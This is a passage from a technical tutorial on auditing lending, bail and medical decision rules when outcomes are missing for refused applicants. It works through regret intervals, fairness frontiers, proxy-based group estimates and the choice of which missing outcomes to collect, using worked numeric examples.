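Suppose the invented lender's score is 0.20 for flagged applicants and 0.05 for unflagged ones, matching their funded default rates. The mean squared error is then 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for flagged applicants and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for unflagged ones. Funded applicants have the same mix of flagged and unflagged in both groups, so their average error is 0.066 in each. Among all applicants, if outcomes are missing at random, the average is 0.081 in A and 0.070 in B, because a larger share of A's applicants are flagged.

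In the bank's figures, at least some of the errors at Γ = 1 seem to cover only funded applications. About half of all applications fall on each side of the median income, so the overall error should be close to 0.153, the midpoint of the errors below the median (0.169) and above it (0.136). The reported overall error is 0.143, which would require only about a fifth of applications to be below the median. That could be true of funded applications, but not of all applications. If the group ranges also start from funded-only errors, 1.69 is not a valid breakdown value for the whole pool of applicants.

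The size of the errors is also hard to reconcile with a default rate of 2%. A score that gave everyone the same 2% risk would have a mean squared error of 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196, about a seventh of the reported 0.143. A constant score would have to give everyone a risk of about 37% to produce an error that large.

The figures may be square roots of the mean squared error, since the square root of 0.0196 is 0.140, close to 0.143. The upper bound at Γ = 2 also fits. If the two thirds of applicants without loans defaulted twice as often as those with loans, the overall default rate would rise by two thirds, and with low scores the mean squared error would rise by nearly as much. Its square root would then rise from 0.143 to about 0.185, close to the reported bound of 0.182.

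The lower bound fits less well. It falls from 0.143 to 0.138 at Γ = 2. With the lower Γ at 1, it can fall only because of applicants with scores above 0.5. A model of a 2% outcome should rarely produce such scores, unless its training data contained extra defaulters to balance the two classes. Adding them would inflate the scores and could explain the high errors without any square root. The description of the audit does not show which explanation is right.

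If the figures are square roots, the breakdown value does not change, because two ranges meet at the same Γ whether or not we take roots. The size of the gap does change, because squaring the two errors gives 0.0286 and 0.0185, so the error would be 54% larger for lower-income applications instead of 24%.

It would also be unclear whether the gap reflects the quality of the score. Mean squared error tends to rise with the default rate when default is rare, even if the score is equally good in both groups. If 2.9% of lower-income borrowers and 1.9% of higher-income ones defaulted, predicting each group's default rate for everyone in it would produce errors of 0.0286 and 0.0185. The area under the curve does not depend on the default rate in this way, and it is almost the same in both groups at Γ = 1.

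## Comparing a proposed rule with current decisions

A lender considering a rule usually has loan officers making the decisions already. It needs to know whether the rule would do better than the officers, and the answer can be clear even when the recall of both is very uncertain.

The audit of groups A and B subtracted opposite ends of two ranges, which was right because the groups contain different people. The rule and the loan officers decide on the same people, so each unseen outcome counts towards both results. Subtracting opposite ends would let the same applicant default in one calculation and repay in the other.

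In group A, current practice refuses the 400 unfunded applicants, while the rule would refuse the 300 flagged ones. For simplicity, this ignores that some unfunded applicants may have turned the loan down. As before, u and v are the numbers of unseen defaulters among flagged and unflagged applicants.

| Group A | Lender funded | Lender refused |
|---|---|---|
| Rule would refuse (flagged) | 80 repaid, 20 defaulted | 200, of whom u would default |
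| Rule would fund (unflagged) | 475 repaid, 25 defaulted | 200, of whom v would default |

Recall here is the share of would-be defaulters who are refused. It is (u + v)/(45 + u + v) for the loan officers and (20 + u)/(45 + u + v) for the rule, so

$$\text{change in recall} = \frac{20-v}{45+u+v}$$

The u defaulters whom both refuse cancel out of the numerator, leaving the 20 defaulters whom only the rule would refuse minus the v whom only the officers refused.

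If unfunded applicants default at 1 to 2 times the funded rate, u lies between 40 and 80 and v between 10 and 20. The change in recall is then between 0 and 0.105, so the rule's recall is at least as high as the officers' while it refuses 100 fewer people. Calculating a separate range for each recall and then subtracting gives a much wider range for the change. The rule's recall lies between 0.571 and 0.741 and the officers' between 0.526 and 0.690, which puts the change between −0.118 and 0.214. The lower figure is impossible because it assumes that 40 of the 200 refused flagged applicants would default when calculating the rule's recall, but that 80 of the same 200 would default when calculating the officers'.

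The sign of the change depends only on v. The rule catches more defaulters if fewer than 20 of the 200 unfunded unflagged applicants would default, a rate of 10%. This is twice the funded rate, so the breakdown value is 2. With separate ranges it would be 1.39. In group B, v lies between 15 and 30, the change in recall is between −0.105 and 0.063, and the breakdown value is 1.33, so the lender has a weaker case for the rule there.

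### Regret intervals

Guerdan and colleagues developed this approach for a wide range of measures and assumptions. They define regret as the new policy's performance minus the current policy's, so a positive value can mean that the new policy is better. The new policy may use only the record, while the current one may also use other information, such as an interview.

The method starts from the eight cells introduced earlier, whose probabilities are the counts in the table divided by 1,000. Only u and v are unknown, and any of the assumptions about unseen outcomes, such as limits from randomly assigned officers, can restrict their values. The regret interval runs from the smallest to the largest difference in performance that the allowed values produce.

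They also prove how much narrower this interval is than the one from subtracting separate ranges. The saving depends on α, the uncertainty about people whom both policies refuse. In group A, between 40 and 80 of the 1,000 applicants are defaulters whom both would refuse, so α is 0.04. In the lender's terms, the minimum savings in width are:

- **Recall:** 2αw/m², where w is the share of applicants whom both policies fund and who default (0.025), and m is the highest possible default rate (0.145).
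- **Precision of refusals:** 2α divided by the larger of the two refusal rates.
- **Share of wrong decisions:** 2α, if both kinds of error count equally.
- **Repayment rate among approved applicants:** zero.

| Change from current practice to the rule, group A | Regret interval | Separate ranges subtracted | Guaranteed saving in width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0 to 0.105 | −0.118 to 0.214 | 0.095 |
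| Precision of refusals | 0.050 to 0.108 | −0.050 to 0.208 | 0.200 |
| Share of wrong decisions | −0.120 to −0.100 | −0.160 to −0.060 | 0.080 |
| Repayment rate among approved | 0.011 to 0.025 | 0.011 to 0.025 | 0 |

The actual saving for recall is 0.227, more than twice the guaranteed minimum. For the other measures the minimum is exact.

The last row shows no gain because people whom both policies refuse never count towards the repayment rate among approved applicants. The lender knows its current rate, 555/600, exactly. The rule's rate is (675 − v)/700, where v is the only unknown and appears once. Guerdan and colleagues call this measure positive predictive value, because in their notation the positive decision is the one that reveals the outcome. If "positive" instead means flagged for refusal, precision corresponds to their negative predictive value, for which the gain is large.

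The cancellation is complete when the lender adds up costs. Suppose that funding a defaulter costs c times as much as refusing someone who would repay. Switching from the officers to the rule changes the total cost by

$$c\,(v-20)+(v-120)$$

and u has disappeared. If the two errors cost the same, the rule is cheaper as long as v is below 70. If a default costs ten times as much, v must be below about 29, which corresponds to a default rate of 14.5%, or 2.9 times the funded rate. The lender can therefore ask its officers a narrower question than how risky refused applicants are in general, namely how risky the ones without a flag are.

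### Estimates, simulations and a hospital programme

Guerdan and colleagues offer a plug-in estimator and a doubly robust one, both with cross-fitting, for estimating the unknown probabilities from detailed records. The estimators' errors behave like those of the corresponding estimators for a single rule.

The printed doubly robust formula has an error. For a yes-or-no rule, it multiplies the sum of the recorded defaults by the sensitivity limit, which weights each record by its chance of funding instead of its chance of refusal. With a limit of 2, it gives a maximum of 2 × 20 = 40 unseen defaulters among group A's flagged applicants, but the correct maximum is 80. A lender can instead use the corrected value φ_u from the section on estimation, which has the right weights.

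In simulations with hidden variables, run over 20 trials of 20,000 cases, the regret interval was narrower than the interval from separate ranges for every measure except positive predictive value. In other simulations, the regret interval showed a difference in true positive rates up to a sensitivity limit of 2.3, compared with 1.4 for separate ranges.

In small samples, the narrower interval contained the true difference less often than the separate ranges, whose extra width made up for errors in the estimates. Both methods depend on the assumption being true. When Guerdan and colleagues set the limit at 1.4 but generated data with stronger confounding, the regret interval missed the true difference. An instrument with little influence on decisions only widened the interval, but one that affected outcomes directly made the interval wrong.

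Guerdan and colleagues apply their method to a real care programme for high-risk patients. The data, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues released in 2019, are a synthetic version of hospital records with the same means and covariances. Doctors, who could see an algorithm's risk score, had enrolled only about 1% of roughly 48,000 patients. With so few recorded outcomes, the interval would have been uninformative without strong assumptions. Guerdan and colleagues therefore kept all 452 enrolled patients and drew 2,000 of the others at random, which raised the enrolment rate to about 18%.

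They asked whether a policy that ignored the doctors and enrolled patients by predicted cost, with a cut-off at the 55th percentile, would do better. With a sensitivity limit of 1.2, the algorithm had a lower negative predictive value (the share of patients left out who did not need the programme) than the doctors overall. The regret interval excluded zero in every subgroup except White patients under 65, while the separate ranges excluded zero only for patients aged 65 and over. The algorithm's expected cost was also higher than the doctors' when leaving out a sick patient was assumed to cost ten times as much as enrolling a healthy one.

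Guerdan and colleagues do not present this as a conclusion about the real programme. There is good reason for caution, because drawing a subsample changed the mix of patients. A limit of 1.2 is also tight for doctors who picked about one patient in a hundred, since they may well have chosen people much sicker than their records suggested.

### Whether another rule would be better for both groups

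A rule can beat current practice and still be worse than some other rule. The fairness-accuracy frontier that Liu and colleagues study consists of the results of rules that no other rule dominates. One rule dominates another if it has no higher error rate for either group and no larger gap between the groups' rates of receiving the decision, and is better on at least one of these three measures.

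In the loan example, replacing the officers' decisions with the flag rule would cut the share of wrong decisions by 10 to 12 percentage points in group A and 18 to 21 points in group B, for multiples from 1 to 2. But the officers refuse 40% of each group, while the rule refuses 30% of A and 20% of B. The rule is more accurate for both groups but has a 10-point gap in refusal rates where the officers have none, so neither is better on both measures.

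Liu and colleagues' test applies to rules based on the record alone, so it does not cover officers who use private information. Suppose, then, that the lender has adopted the flag rule and a critic claims that a better one exists. The unseen outcomes affect the error rates of the flag rule and of every possible rival, so a fair test must compare them under the same pattern of outcomes. There are infinitely many patterns, but Liu and colleagues prove that checking one is enough.

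A proposed rule compares least favorably with the current rule when the current rule is right about everyone whose outcome is missing. If the two rules agree about a person, that person's missing outcome does not affect the difference between them. If they disagree, the proposed rule does worst when the current rule is right. A proposed rule that performs better than the current rule in this case therefore performs better whatever the missing outcomes are.

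For example, suppose the lender's records also show how long applicants have been in their jobs, and that some flagged applicants have had the same employer for ten years:

| Flagged, ten years with one employer | Funded, repaid | Funded, defaulted | Not funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55 | 5 | 20 |
| Group B | 45 | 5 | 10 |

A new rule would approve these applicants and otherwise copy the old one. For every 1,000 applicants in group A, it corrects 55 recorded errors, makes 5 new ones and, at worst, makes 20 more among the unfunded, so there are at least 30 fewer errors. In group B, it corrects 45, makes 5 new ones and, at worst, makes 10 more among the unfunded, which also leaves at least 30 fewer. Refusals fall from 30% to 22% in group A and from 20% to 14% in group B, so the gap narrows from 10 points to 8. The new rule is therefore more accurate for both groups and fairer by this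 measure, whatever the unfunded applicants would have done.

The general test searches over weights for the two groups' errors and for the gap in decisions. For each set of weights, it adds up the gains from reversing the current decision wherever that would lower the weighted sum of errors and gap, assuming the least favourable pattern. It then adds a penalty for weights that would reward a wider gap. If the resulting total is zero for some set of weights, the current rule could be on the frontier. Otherwise, with the two groups' weights summing to one, the smallest total is the largest reduction in error that a single rule at least as fair as the current one can guarantee in each group.

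This search is a convex problem with two free variables, so it is easy to solve once the analyst has estimated the observed rates. But it requires recorded examples of both outcomes, and members of both groups, for essentially every kind of record. A lender that has never funded certain kinds of applicants does not meet that condition. Liu and colleagues are still developing a procedure that accounts for sampling error in this version of the test and have not yet published an application.

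Liu and colleagues' existing test, which assumes that outcomes are missing at random, does account for sampling error. A natural test statistic compares the current rule's estimated results with the estimated frontier. If the current rule is on the frontier, the two estimates nearly coincide and their difference has almost no random variation. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by randomly giving each person a weight of 0.5 or 1.5 in one estimate and the opposite weight in the other. They then calculate critical values with a bootstrap. The random weights somewhat reduce the test's power to detect small improvements.

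For lending, the choice of accuracy measure matters more than any of these technical conditions. Classification error gives equal weight to a wrongful refusal and a default, so minimising it means approving everyone whose chance of default is below 50%. If a default cost five times as much as a wrongful refusal, the new rule above would no longer be a guaranteed improvement. Counting each wrongful refusal as 1, group A would in the worst case gain 55 from corrected refusals and lose 125 from 25 defaults.

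Limits on the unseen default rate can restore the guarantee, because the same worst-case reasoning works for any two rules. If the unseen rate is 1 to 2 times the observed rate, at most 3.3 of the 20 unfunded applicants in group A would default on average. The gain for group A is then at least 55 + 16.7 − 5 × 8.3, or 30 units of cost, and for group B at least 18.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

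Under American employment law, whether a better rule exists can decide a case. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes the usual steps. The plaintiff first shows disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice affects a protected group more harshly. The employer can answer that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The plaintiff must then prove that a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need without undue hardship.

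Missing outcomes make that last step difficult. An employer sees job performance only among the people it hired, so nobody knows how well an alternative rule would do on the rejected applicants it would have hired. If, whatever the missing outcomes are, the plaintiff's rule is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, the employer cannot object that the rejected applicants might have performed badly.

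Failing to find such a rule does not give the employer an equally strong defence, because it shows only that the current rule could be on the frontier if the missing outcomes were as favourable to it as possible. Under more plausible outcomes, a better alternative might still exist. To rule one out, the employer needs a defensible assumption about the people it rejected.

It is also unsettled how far a firm must search for a less discriminatory model. Another search might always find one, so *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers a procedure for establishing that a firm has searched enough. The same paper quotes the US Department of Housing and Urban Development as saying that an alternative is not ruled out merely because it would cost somewhat more. If a small loss of accuracy is acceptable, the relevant figure is the largest possible loss,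 which is the worst end of the regret interval.

These questions remain in the law, but federal agencies are pursuing them less. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). In October 2026, two organisations sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for removing or narrowing three protections in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

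### Randomly giving or withholding advice

An organisation that keeps humans in charge can learn some of this by experiment. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), examine experiments in which decision-makers see an algorithm's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases. Decision-makers can still use private information, and researchers can analyse the results without assuming any limit on how much it affects their decisions.

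Suppose that officers see the rule's flag for 1,000 applicants and do not see it for another 1,000:

| | Funded, repaid | Funded, defaulted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the flag | 555 | 45 | 400 |
| With the flag | 610 | 40 | 350 |

The officers refused some applicants who would have repaid, and we can't count them in either half. But random assignment gives both halves the same number of would-be repayers, apart from chance. Since officers with the flag funded 55 more of them, they must have refused 55 fewer. By the same reasoning, they refused 5 more defaulters. Seeing the flag therefore reduced wrong decisions by 60 per 1,000, or 6 percentage points. This estimate requires no assumption about any refused applicant.

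The gain in recall can still only be bounded, between 0.013 and 0.111. It equals 5 divided by the number of would-be defaulters, which could be anything from 45 to 390 per 1,000. The lower limit comes from the defaults among applicants whose officers did not see the flag, and the upper limit from the 610 repayments among those whose officers did. Ben-Michael and colleagues show in *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that each system's own error rate can also only be bounded.

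The design assumes that the advice affects outcomes only through the decision. This assumption would fail if an officer told applicants about the flag and this changed their behaviour. The design also assumes that advice in one case does not affect decisions in others, which is harder to defend if officers learn from the flags they see.

An experiment of this kind never lets the algorithm decide alone, so we can only bound the difference between the algorithm and the humans. The missing outcomes that matter are again those of people the algorithm would approve but the humans refused. With data from one group of officers, the width of the range for the difference in wrong decisions is twice the share of such people. That share is 20% in group A's original records, so with no assumptions the range is 40 percentage points wide. Data from a second group of officers, with or without advice, can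 narrow the range because those officers may have funded some applicants of the kinds the first group refused.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to interim data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, with 1,891 first-arrest cases. In each case, a judge either released the person without a deposit or imposed cash bail. In a random half of cases, the judge saw the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history. A correct decision was to impose bail only on people who would have committed a new crime if released without it. Cash bail does not always keep someone in jail, because some people pay it.

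When the judge did not see the algorithm's recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) but did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions. The algorithm alone would have imposed unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge, even after allowing for the missing outcomes.

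The data favour the judge over the algorithm overall if an unnecessary bail order is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime. At lower ratios, including equal weights, the comparison is inconclusive. The algorithm was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked Llama 3, a 2024 language model, to make the same decisions, and it too was harsher than the judge. The method needs only the algorithm's decision in each case, so they could test Llama 3 on the existing trial data without showing its recommendations to a judge.

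## Common errors, and which missing outcomes to collect

When a lender calculates a range for recall and puts a confidence interval around it, the result allows for missing outcomes and for chance. The range can still be wrong if the lender has too little data on some applicants, if it recorded the wrong outcome, or if its applicants have changed. Most of these errors leave signs in the data, and collecting some of the missing outcomes can correct several of them. It can also narrow the range, by an amount that depends heavily on which outcomes the lender collects.

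### Applicants whom the lender almost never funded

Where funding was rare, the corrected estimates depend on a few heavily weighted people, such as the 10 funded applicants who represent all 150 in group A's poor credit band. To detect this, a lender can list the largest weights and check how far the bounds move when it leaves those applicants out.

The usual response is trimming, which drops everyone whose chance of having an observed outcome falls below a cut-off. *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?* (2025) describes 10% as the typical rule of thumb. Applicants in the poor band have a 6.7% chance of funding, so this rule would remove the whole band and change the group whose precision is being estimated. If outcomes are missing at random within each band, precision is 0.33 among all 300 flagged applicants, but only 25/150, or 0.167, among the 150 who remain.

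A milder version keeps everyone and caps the weights. *Three Routes to One Answer* (2026) sets a minimum chance of 0.025, which caps each weight at 40, and counts how many people the cap affects. In its data on 1,566 people, the cap affects nobody, so it cannot have changed the result. In the poor band, a cap of 10 would lower a weighting-only estimate of precision from 0.33 to 0.25.

The choice of cut-off can determine the result. Ma, Huang and Namkoong (2025), in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, simulated an analyst who tries five cut-offs from 0.01 to 0.05 and keeps the one that gives the shortest confidence interval. As the number of people with little data grew, the interval moved away from the true effect. It was short because the chosen cut-off excluded the people about whom the data were least informative.

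*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) proposes using the ordinary estimate where there are enough data and worst-case bounds everywhere else. The range is then no wider than the share of people without enough data. For group A's flagged applicants, the ordinary estimate gives 25 defaulters in the middling band and the worst-case bounds give 5 to 145 in the poor band, so precision is between 0.10 and 0.567. The range is wide because half of the flagged applicants are in the poor band. If only 5% were in that band, the range would be at most 0.05 wide.

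Ma and colleagues offer a less drastic remedy. They assume that the outcome cannot change too abruptly between people with similar records, so well-observed people provide some information about others like them. They then allow increasingly steep changes until the conclusion fails. The steepness at which it fails is the breakdown value for extrapolation, which they compare with the steepness they see where data are plentiful.

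Some lenders have no outcome data on a large part of their pool. Mansouri analysed 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender. Of these, 180,903 had credit scores below the company's minimum of 660, and none led to a loan. A multiple of the funded default rate has no meaning for these applicants, because the rate itself is extrapolated from a regression fitted to people with higher scores.

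This can change which model looks best. Mansouri compared three models by their average loss on the worst 5% of cases. The model that did best on funded loans did worst on the full set of applicants, even assuming that unfunded applicants default at the rates the regression predicts.

### Recorded outcomes that measure the wrong thing

An arrest is not the same as an offence, and the cost of a patient's care is not the same as illness. Suppose that the record catches a share s₁ of the true positives among flagged people and a share s₀ among unflagged people, and never records a positive by mistake. Then

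$$\text{odds of recall in the record} = \frac{s_1}{s_0} \times \text{true odds of recall}$$

If police concentrate on the people a rule flags, arrests might catch 60% of offenders among them and 30% among everyone else. A true recall of 0.50 would then be recorded as 0.667. Recorded precision would be too low, because it counts only 60% of the flagged offenders. Collecting arrest records for more people, or even for everyone, would not correct these errors.

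A recorded outcome can be misleading if a second measure disagrees with it by different amounts for flagged and unflagged people, or for different groups. For crime, the second measure could be a survey of victims. For illness measured by the cost of care, it could be test results, because a patient with poor access to care may be very ill and still cost little. The Australian bank counted only defaults within five months, so a borrower who stopped paying in the eighth month counts as a repayer. Such a lender can follow older loans for longer and check whether late defaults are more common among unflagged borrowers.

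If no better measure exists, the lender can set limits on s₁/s₀, as it did for the unseen default rate. With multiples of 1 to 2, group A's recall was between 0.571 and 0.741. If s₁/s₀ could also vary from 0.8 to 1.25, recall would be between 0.516 and 0.781.

### A population that has changed

Recall depends on the mix of applicants as well as on default rates. Suppose outcomes are missing at random, and the rule flags 50% of next year's group A applicants instead of 30%. If default rates stay at 20% for flagged applicants and 5% for unflagged ones, every 1,000 applicants would include 100 flagged defaulters and 25 unflagged ones. Recall would rise from 0.632 to 0.80, while precision would stay at 0.20.

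The lender can detect a change in the mix of applicants by comparing the records of old and new applicants, and can correct for it by recalculating the bounds with the new mix. A change in the default rate among people with the same record is harder to detect, because it appears only when new loans go bad. Until then, the lender has to widen its limits to allow for it.

An auditor may not have individual records from the new population. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which was trained on data from three healthcare systems and then used in hospitals across the United States. Critics later found that it performed poorly outside those three systems. The paper's method starts with the variables that determined who got into the data. It reweights on those whose distribution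 in the wider population is known, such as income. For those where the auditor may know only averages and variances, such as disability, it takes the worst case.

For example, suppose that within an income group the model misses 5% of patients without a disability and raises a false alarm for 10% of them, while for disabled patients the figures are 25% and 5%. The bound adds the higher rate for each kind of mistake, 25% and 10%, to get 35%. The total error rates are 15% for patients without a disability and 30% for disabled patients, so no mix of the two could exceed 30%, and the bound is valid but not sharp. The bound fails if the records lack a variable that determined who got into the data.

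### Limits chosen after seeing the result

The recall gap between groups A and B holds only while the upper Γ is below 1.79, so an analyst could choose 1.5 to report a gap or 2 to avoid reporting one. A single Γ just on the convenient side of this breakdown value, with no reason given, is a sign that the analyst chose it to get the desired result.

Choosing which recorded variables to use after seeing the result has the same effect, since adding the credit score raised both ends of group A's precision range.

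The remedy is to write down the limit, the benchmark behind it and the list of variables before calculating anything, and then to report the bounds for a series of limits. An analyst may search for a favourable setting if the confidence intervals account for the search. Susmann and colleagues provide intervals that hold for every trimming cut-off at once, so an analyst may report the narrowest. Mansouri likewise warns that choosing Γ from the data requires intervals that are jointly valid for all the values considered.

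### Sampling error mistaken for the identified range

A larger sample reduces the width due to sampling error but not the width due to missing outcomes. In a simulation, Mansouri increased the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 people. The average width of the reported range, including the margin for sampling error, fell from 0.614 to 0.147, while the width that missing outcomes alone would cause stayed at 0.095. The excess therefore fell from 0.519 to 0.052, the tenfold drop expected from a hundredfold increase in data.

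A lender can check whether its interval is wide because of sampling or missing outcomes by recalculating it on a random half of its applicants. The part of the width due to sampling grows by about 41%, while the part due to missing outcomes stays roughly the same. If the interval hardly changes, it is wide mainly because of missing outcomes.

The ranges need both a high enough limit on the odds ratio and a margin for sampling error. In another experiment, Mansouri took loans with known outcomes, hid about 55% of the outcomes in a way that depended on the outcome, and repeated this 20 times. The true odds ratio between hidden and observed outcomes went up to 3. With the limit correctly set at 3, ranges without a margin contained the true value only 11 to 14 times out of 20, while ranges with one contained it 19 or 20 times. With any tested limit below 2, the ranges without a margin never contained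 it.

### When group membership is missing

An audit of groups A and B assumes that the lender knows each applicant's group. American lenders are generally not allowed to collect applicants' race for credit cards, car loans or student loans, so regulators and researchers often estimate it from surnames and addresses using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in the analysis that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

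Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, show that such data generally fix only a range for the disparity. Suppose a lender knows how many applicants it approved in each of two areas, and a census shows the racial mix of each area:

| | Applicants | Black applicants | Approved | Black and approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
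| Area 1 | 100 | 10 | 80 | 0 to 10 |
| Area 2 | 100 | 90 | 50 | 40 to 50 |

The last column uses the same arithmetic that bounded the number of patients who both needed Paxlovid and received it. In area 2, the lender refused only 50 people, so it must have approved at least 40 of the 90 Black applicants. Overall, it approved between 40 and 60 of the 100 Black applicants and between 70 and 90 of the 100 white ones. The gap is therefore between 10 and 50 percentage points, so the lender can be sure there is a gap without knowing any applicant's race.

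If approval did not depend on race within each area, the gap would be 24 points. If the lender assigned everyone the most likely race for their area, it would calculate a gap of 30 points, because it would count everyone refused in area 2 as Black.

In other cases, assigning the most likely race makes a gap look too small. *ℓBISG* (2026) considers people in a single area and assumes that names are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race. The estimated gap then shrinks in proportion to the errors. If 15% of the people labelled white and 10% of those labelled Black are mislabelled, a true gap of 20 points appears as 15. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds the same tendency in regressions, even when the labels are mostly accurate. But in its data on North Carolina voters, the errors also varied with the racial mix and income of each postal area,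 which could make a disparity look larger or smaller. An auditor therefore cannot assume that an estimate based on guessed race understates the disparity.

Kallus and colleagues applied their bounds to 14,903 American mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies for race. Applicants report their race, so the true gaps in approval were available as a check. The ranges contained the true gaps but were wide and included zero. Sampling error was small, so more applications would not have narrowed the ranges much, but better proxies would have. In a second study, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race so well that the ranges were narrow.

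Proxies can also give a nearly exact answer when they predict the decision rather than the group. From 2012 to 2023, a Dutch agency used a score to choose which students' claims of living away from their parents to check. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, had no individual data on migration background, but they had the share of students with a non-European background for each combination of education, age and distance from parents. Because the score used only those three characteristics, all students in a combination had the same score, so the shares are enough to calculate each group's flag rate almost exactly.

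The agency had reviewed only 3,179 of the 298,882 students in the two years studied, so Holstege and colleagues could not measure recall and compared flag rates instead. In the cluster with the highest flag rate, the agency had classed 50% of students as high risk, and an estimated 41% had a non-European background. In the cluster with the lowest flag rate, the figures were 3% and 10%.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) has a more reassuring headline result, but it needs careful reading. The study simulated audits on American census data in which the auditor recommends one of five ways to train a model. Hiding some or all of the group labels changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with all the labels but a different random seed changed it in 53.8%.

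The two figures are not fully comparable because the reruns also drew different people, while the runs with hidden labels kept the same ones. Tomar hid the labels only during training and still used everyone's true group to measure the gaps, so the result shows that recommendations are unstable, but not that an auditor can measure a gap without labels.

Tomar advises that an audit should report how much its results change on a rerun, how many people's group membership is unknown, and whether it is unknown more often for some groups than for others. This advice applies to bounds too. Cross-fitted bounds depend on a random division of the data, so a lender can recompute them with several random divisions and report the spread.

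### Which outcomes narrow the range most

The next table uses multiples of 1 to 2. It shows what would happen if the lender learned all the missing outcomes in one cell and the default rate there was near the middle of its assumed range.

| Outcomes learned | Number | Would default | Group A's recall | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | | 0.571 to 0.741 | −0.029 to 0.320 |
| A, flagged | 200 | 60 | 0.640 to 0.696 | 0.040 to 0.275 |
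| A, unflagged | 200 | 15 | 0.600 to 0.714 | 0 to 0.293 |
| B, flagged | 100 | 30 | 0.571 to 0.741 | 0.016 to 0.265 |
| B, unflagged | 300 | 22 | 0.571 to 0.741 | 0.011 to 0.281 |

Collecting the missing outcomes of flagged applicants cut the width of the bounds on group A's recall from 0.170 to 0.056, while collecting those of unflagged applicants cut it only to 0.114. Learning an outcome narrows the bounds by roughly the uncertainty about that outcome times its effect on the measure. The assumed default rate spans 20 points for flagged applicants (20% to 40%) and 5 points for unflagged ones (5% to 10%). With N defaulters and a recall R of about 0.65, one more flagged defaulter raises recall by about (1 − R)/N, and one more unflagged defaulter lowers it by about R/N. The products are 0.20 × 0.35/N = 0.07/N and 0.05 × 0.65/N ≈ 0.033/N, so learning a flagged applicant's outcome narrows the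 bounds about twice as much.

Which missing outcomes to collect depends on the question. For the gap between the groups, outcomes from B's flagged applicants are the most efficient to collect, because 100 of them narrow the range nearly as much as 200 from A's flagged applicants. For precision, only the outcomes of flagged applicants help, and for the comparison with the loan officers, only those of unflagged applicants do.

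Cost can reverse the order in which to collect outcomes. If the lender learns outcomes by making loans, its main cost is defaults. Making the flagged loans in group A would produce 60 defaults and narrow the recall range by 0.113. Making the unflagged ones would produce 15 defaults and narrow it by 0.055, about twice as much per default.

Mansouri proves that, for a fixed model and a fixed threshold that defines a large loss, the cheapest way to reach a target width is to collect first the outcomes that remove the most ambiguity per unit of cost. In the experiment with hidden loan outcomes, recovering about 16% of them in this order removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, while recovering the same number at random removed 16%.

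A narrow range does not mean the model is good. A model that gives everyone a 50% risk has the same squared error whether or not they default, so its range has no width and collecting missing outcomes would not change it.

### Outcomes that exist and outcomes that do not

In some settings, the missing outcome already exists and someone only has to check it. Whether a card payment was fraudulent or a post broke the rules does not depend on whether the system flagged it, so investigators can review a sample of unflagged payments or posts without changing what happened. Mansouri gives the example of a hospital that does not know how patients fared after they went elsewhere, but can find out by linking its records to those of other providers.

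A lender can learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid only by making the loan and waiting for it to run its course. Defaults cost the lender money and harm borrowers who could not afford the debt. The loan must have the terms the audit covers, since a cheap trial loan may have fewer defaults than an ordinary one. Some applicants will turn the loan down, so their outcomes will stay missing. To collect the missing outcomes in bail decisions, a court would have to release people whom a judge would have detained, which is much harder to justify.

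Lenders do make such loans. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, used data from Monedo, an online lender that had approved some applications at random. They tried to predict how a credit score would perform on these random loans using only the lender's other records, and measured the typical error of each method:

| Method | Error in area under the curve | Error in default rate among approved |
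|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants only | 0.123 | 0.036 |
| Reweighting accepted applicants | 0.128 | 0.032 |
| Doubly robust | not available | 0.117 |
| Filling in outcomes from a prior score | 0.011 | 0.013 |

The last method draws each refused applicant's outcome many times, using an existing score as the chance of default, and averages the results. It did best here, but it gives one number, whose accuracy depends on the score being roughly right for refused applicants. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so there was little room for loan officers' private information to affect them. The doubly robust method did badly, which Kozodoi and colleagues attribute partly to the large number of variables and partly to the changes needed to apply it to credit scoring. They needed the random loans to find out which method to trust.

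### Random audits beside targeted ones

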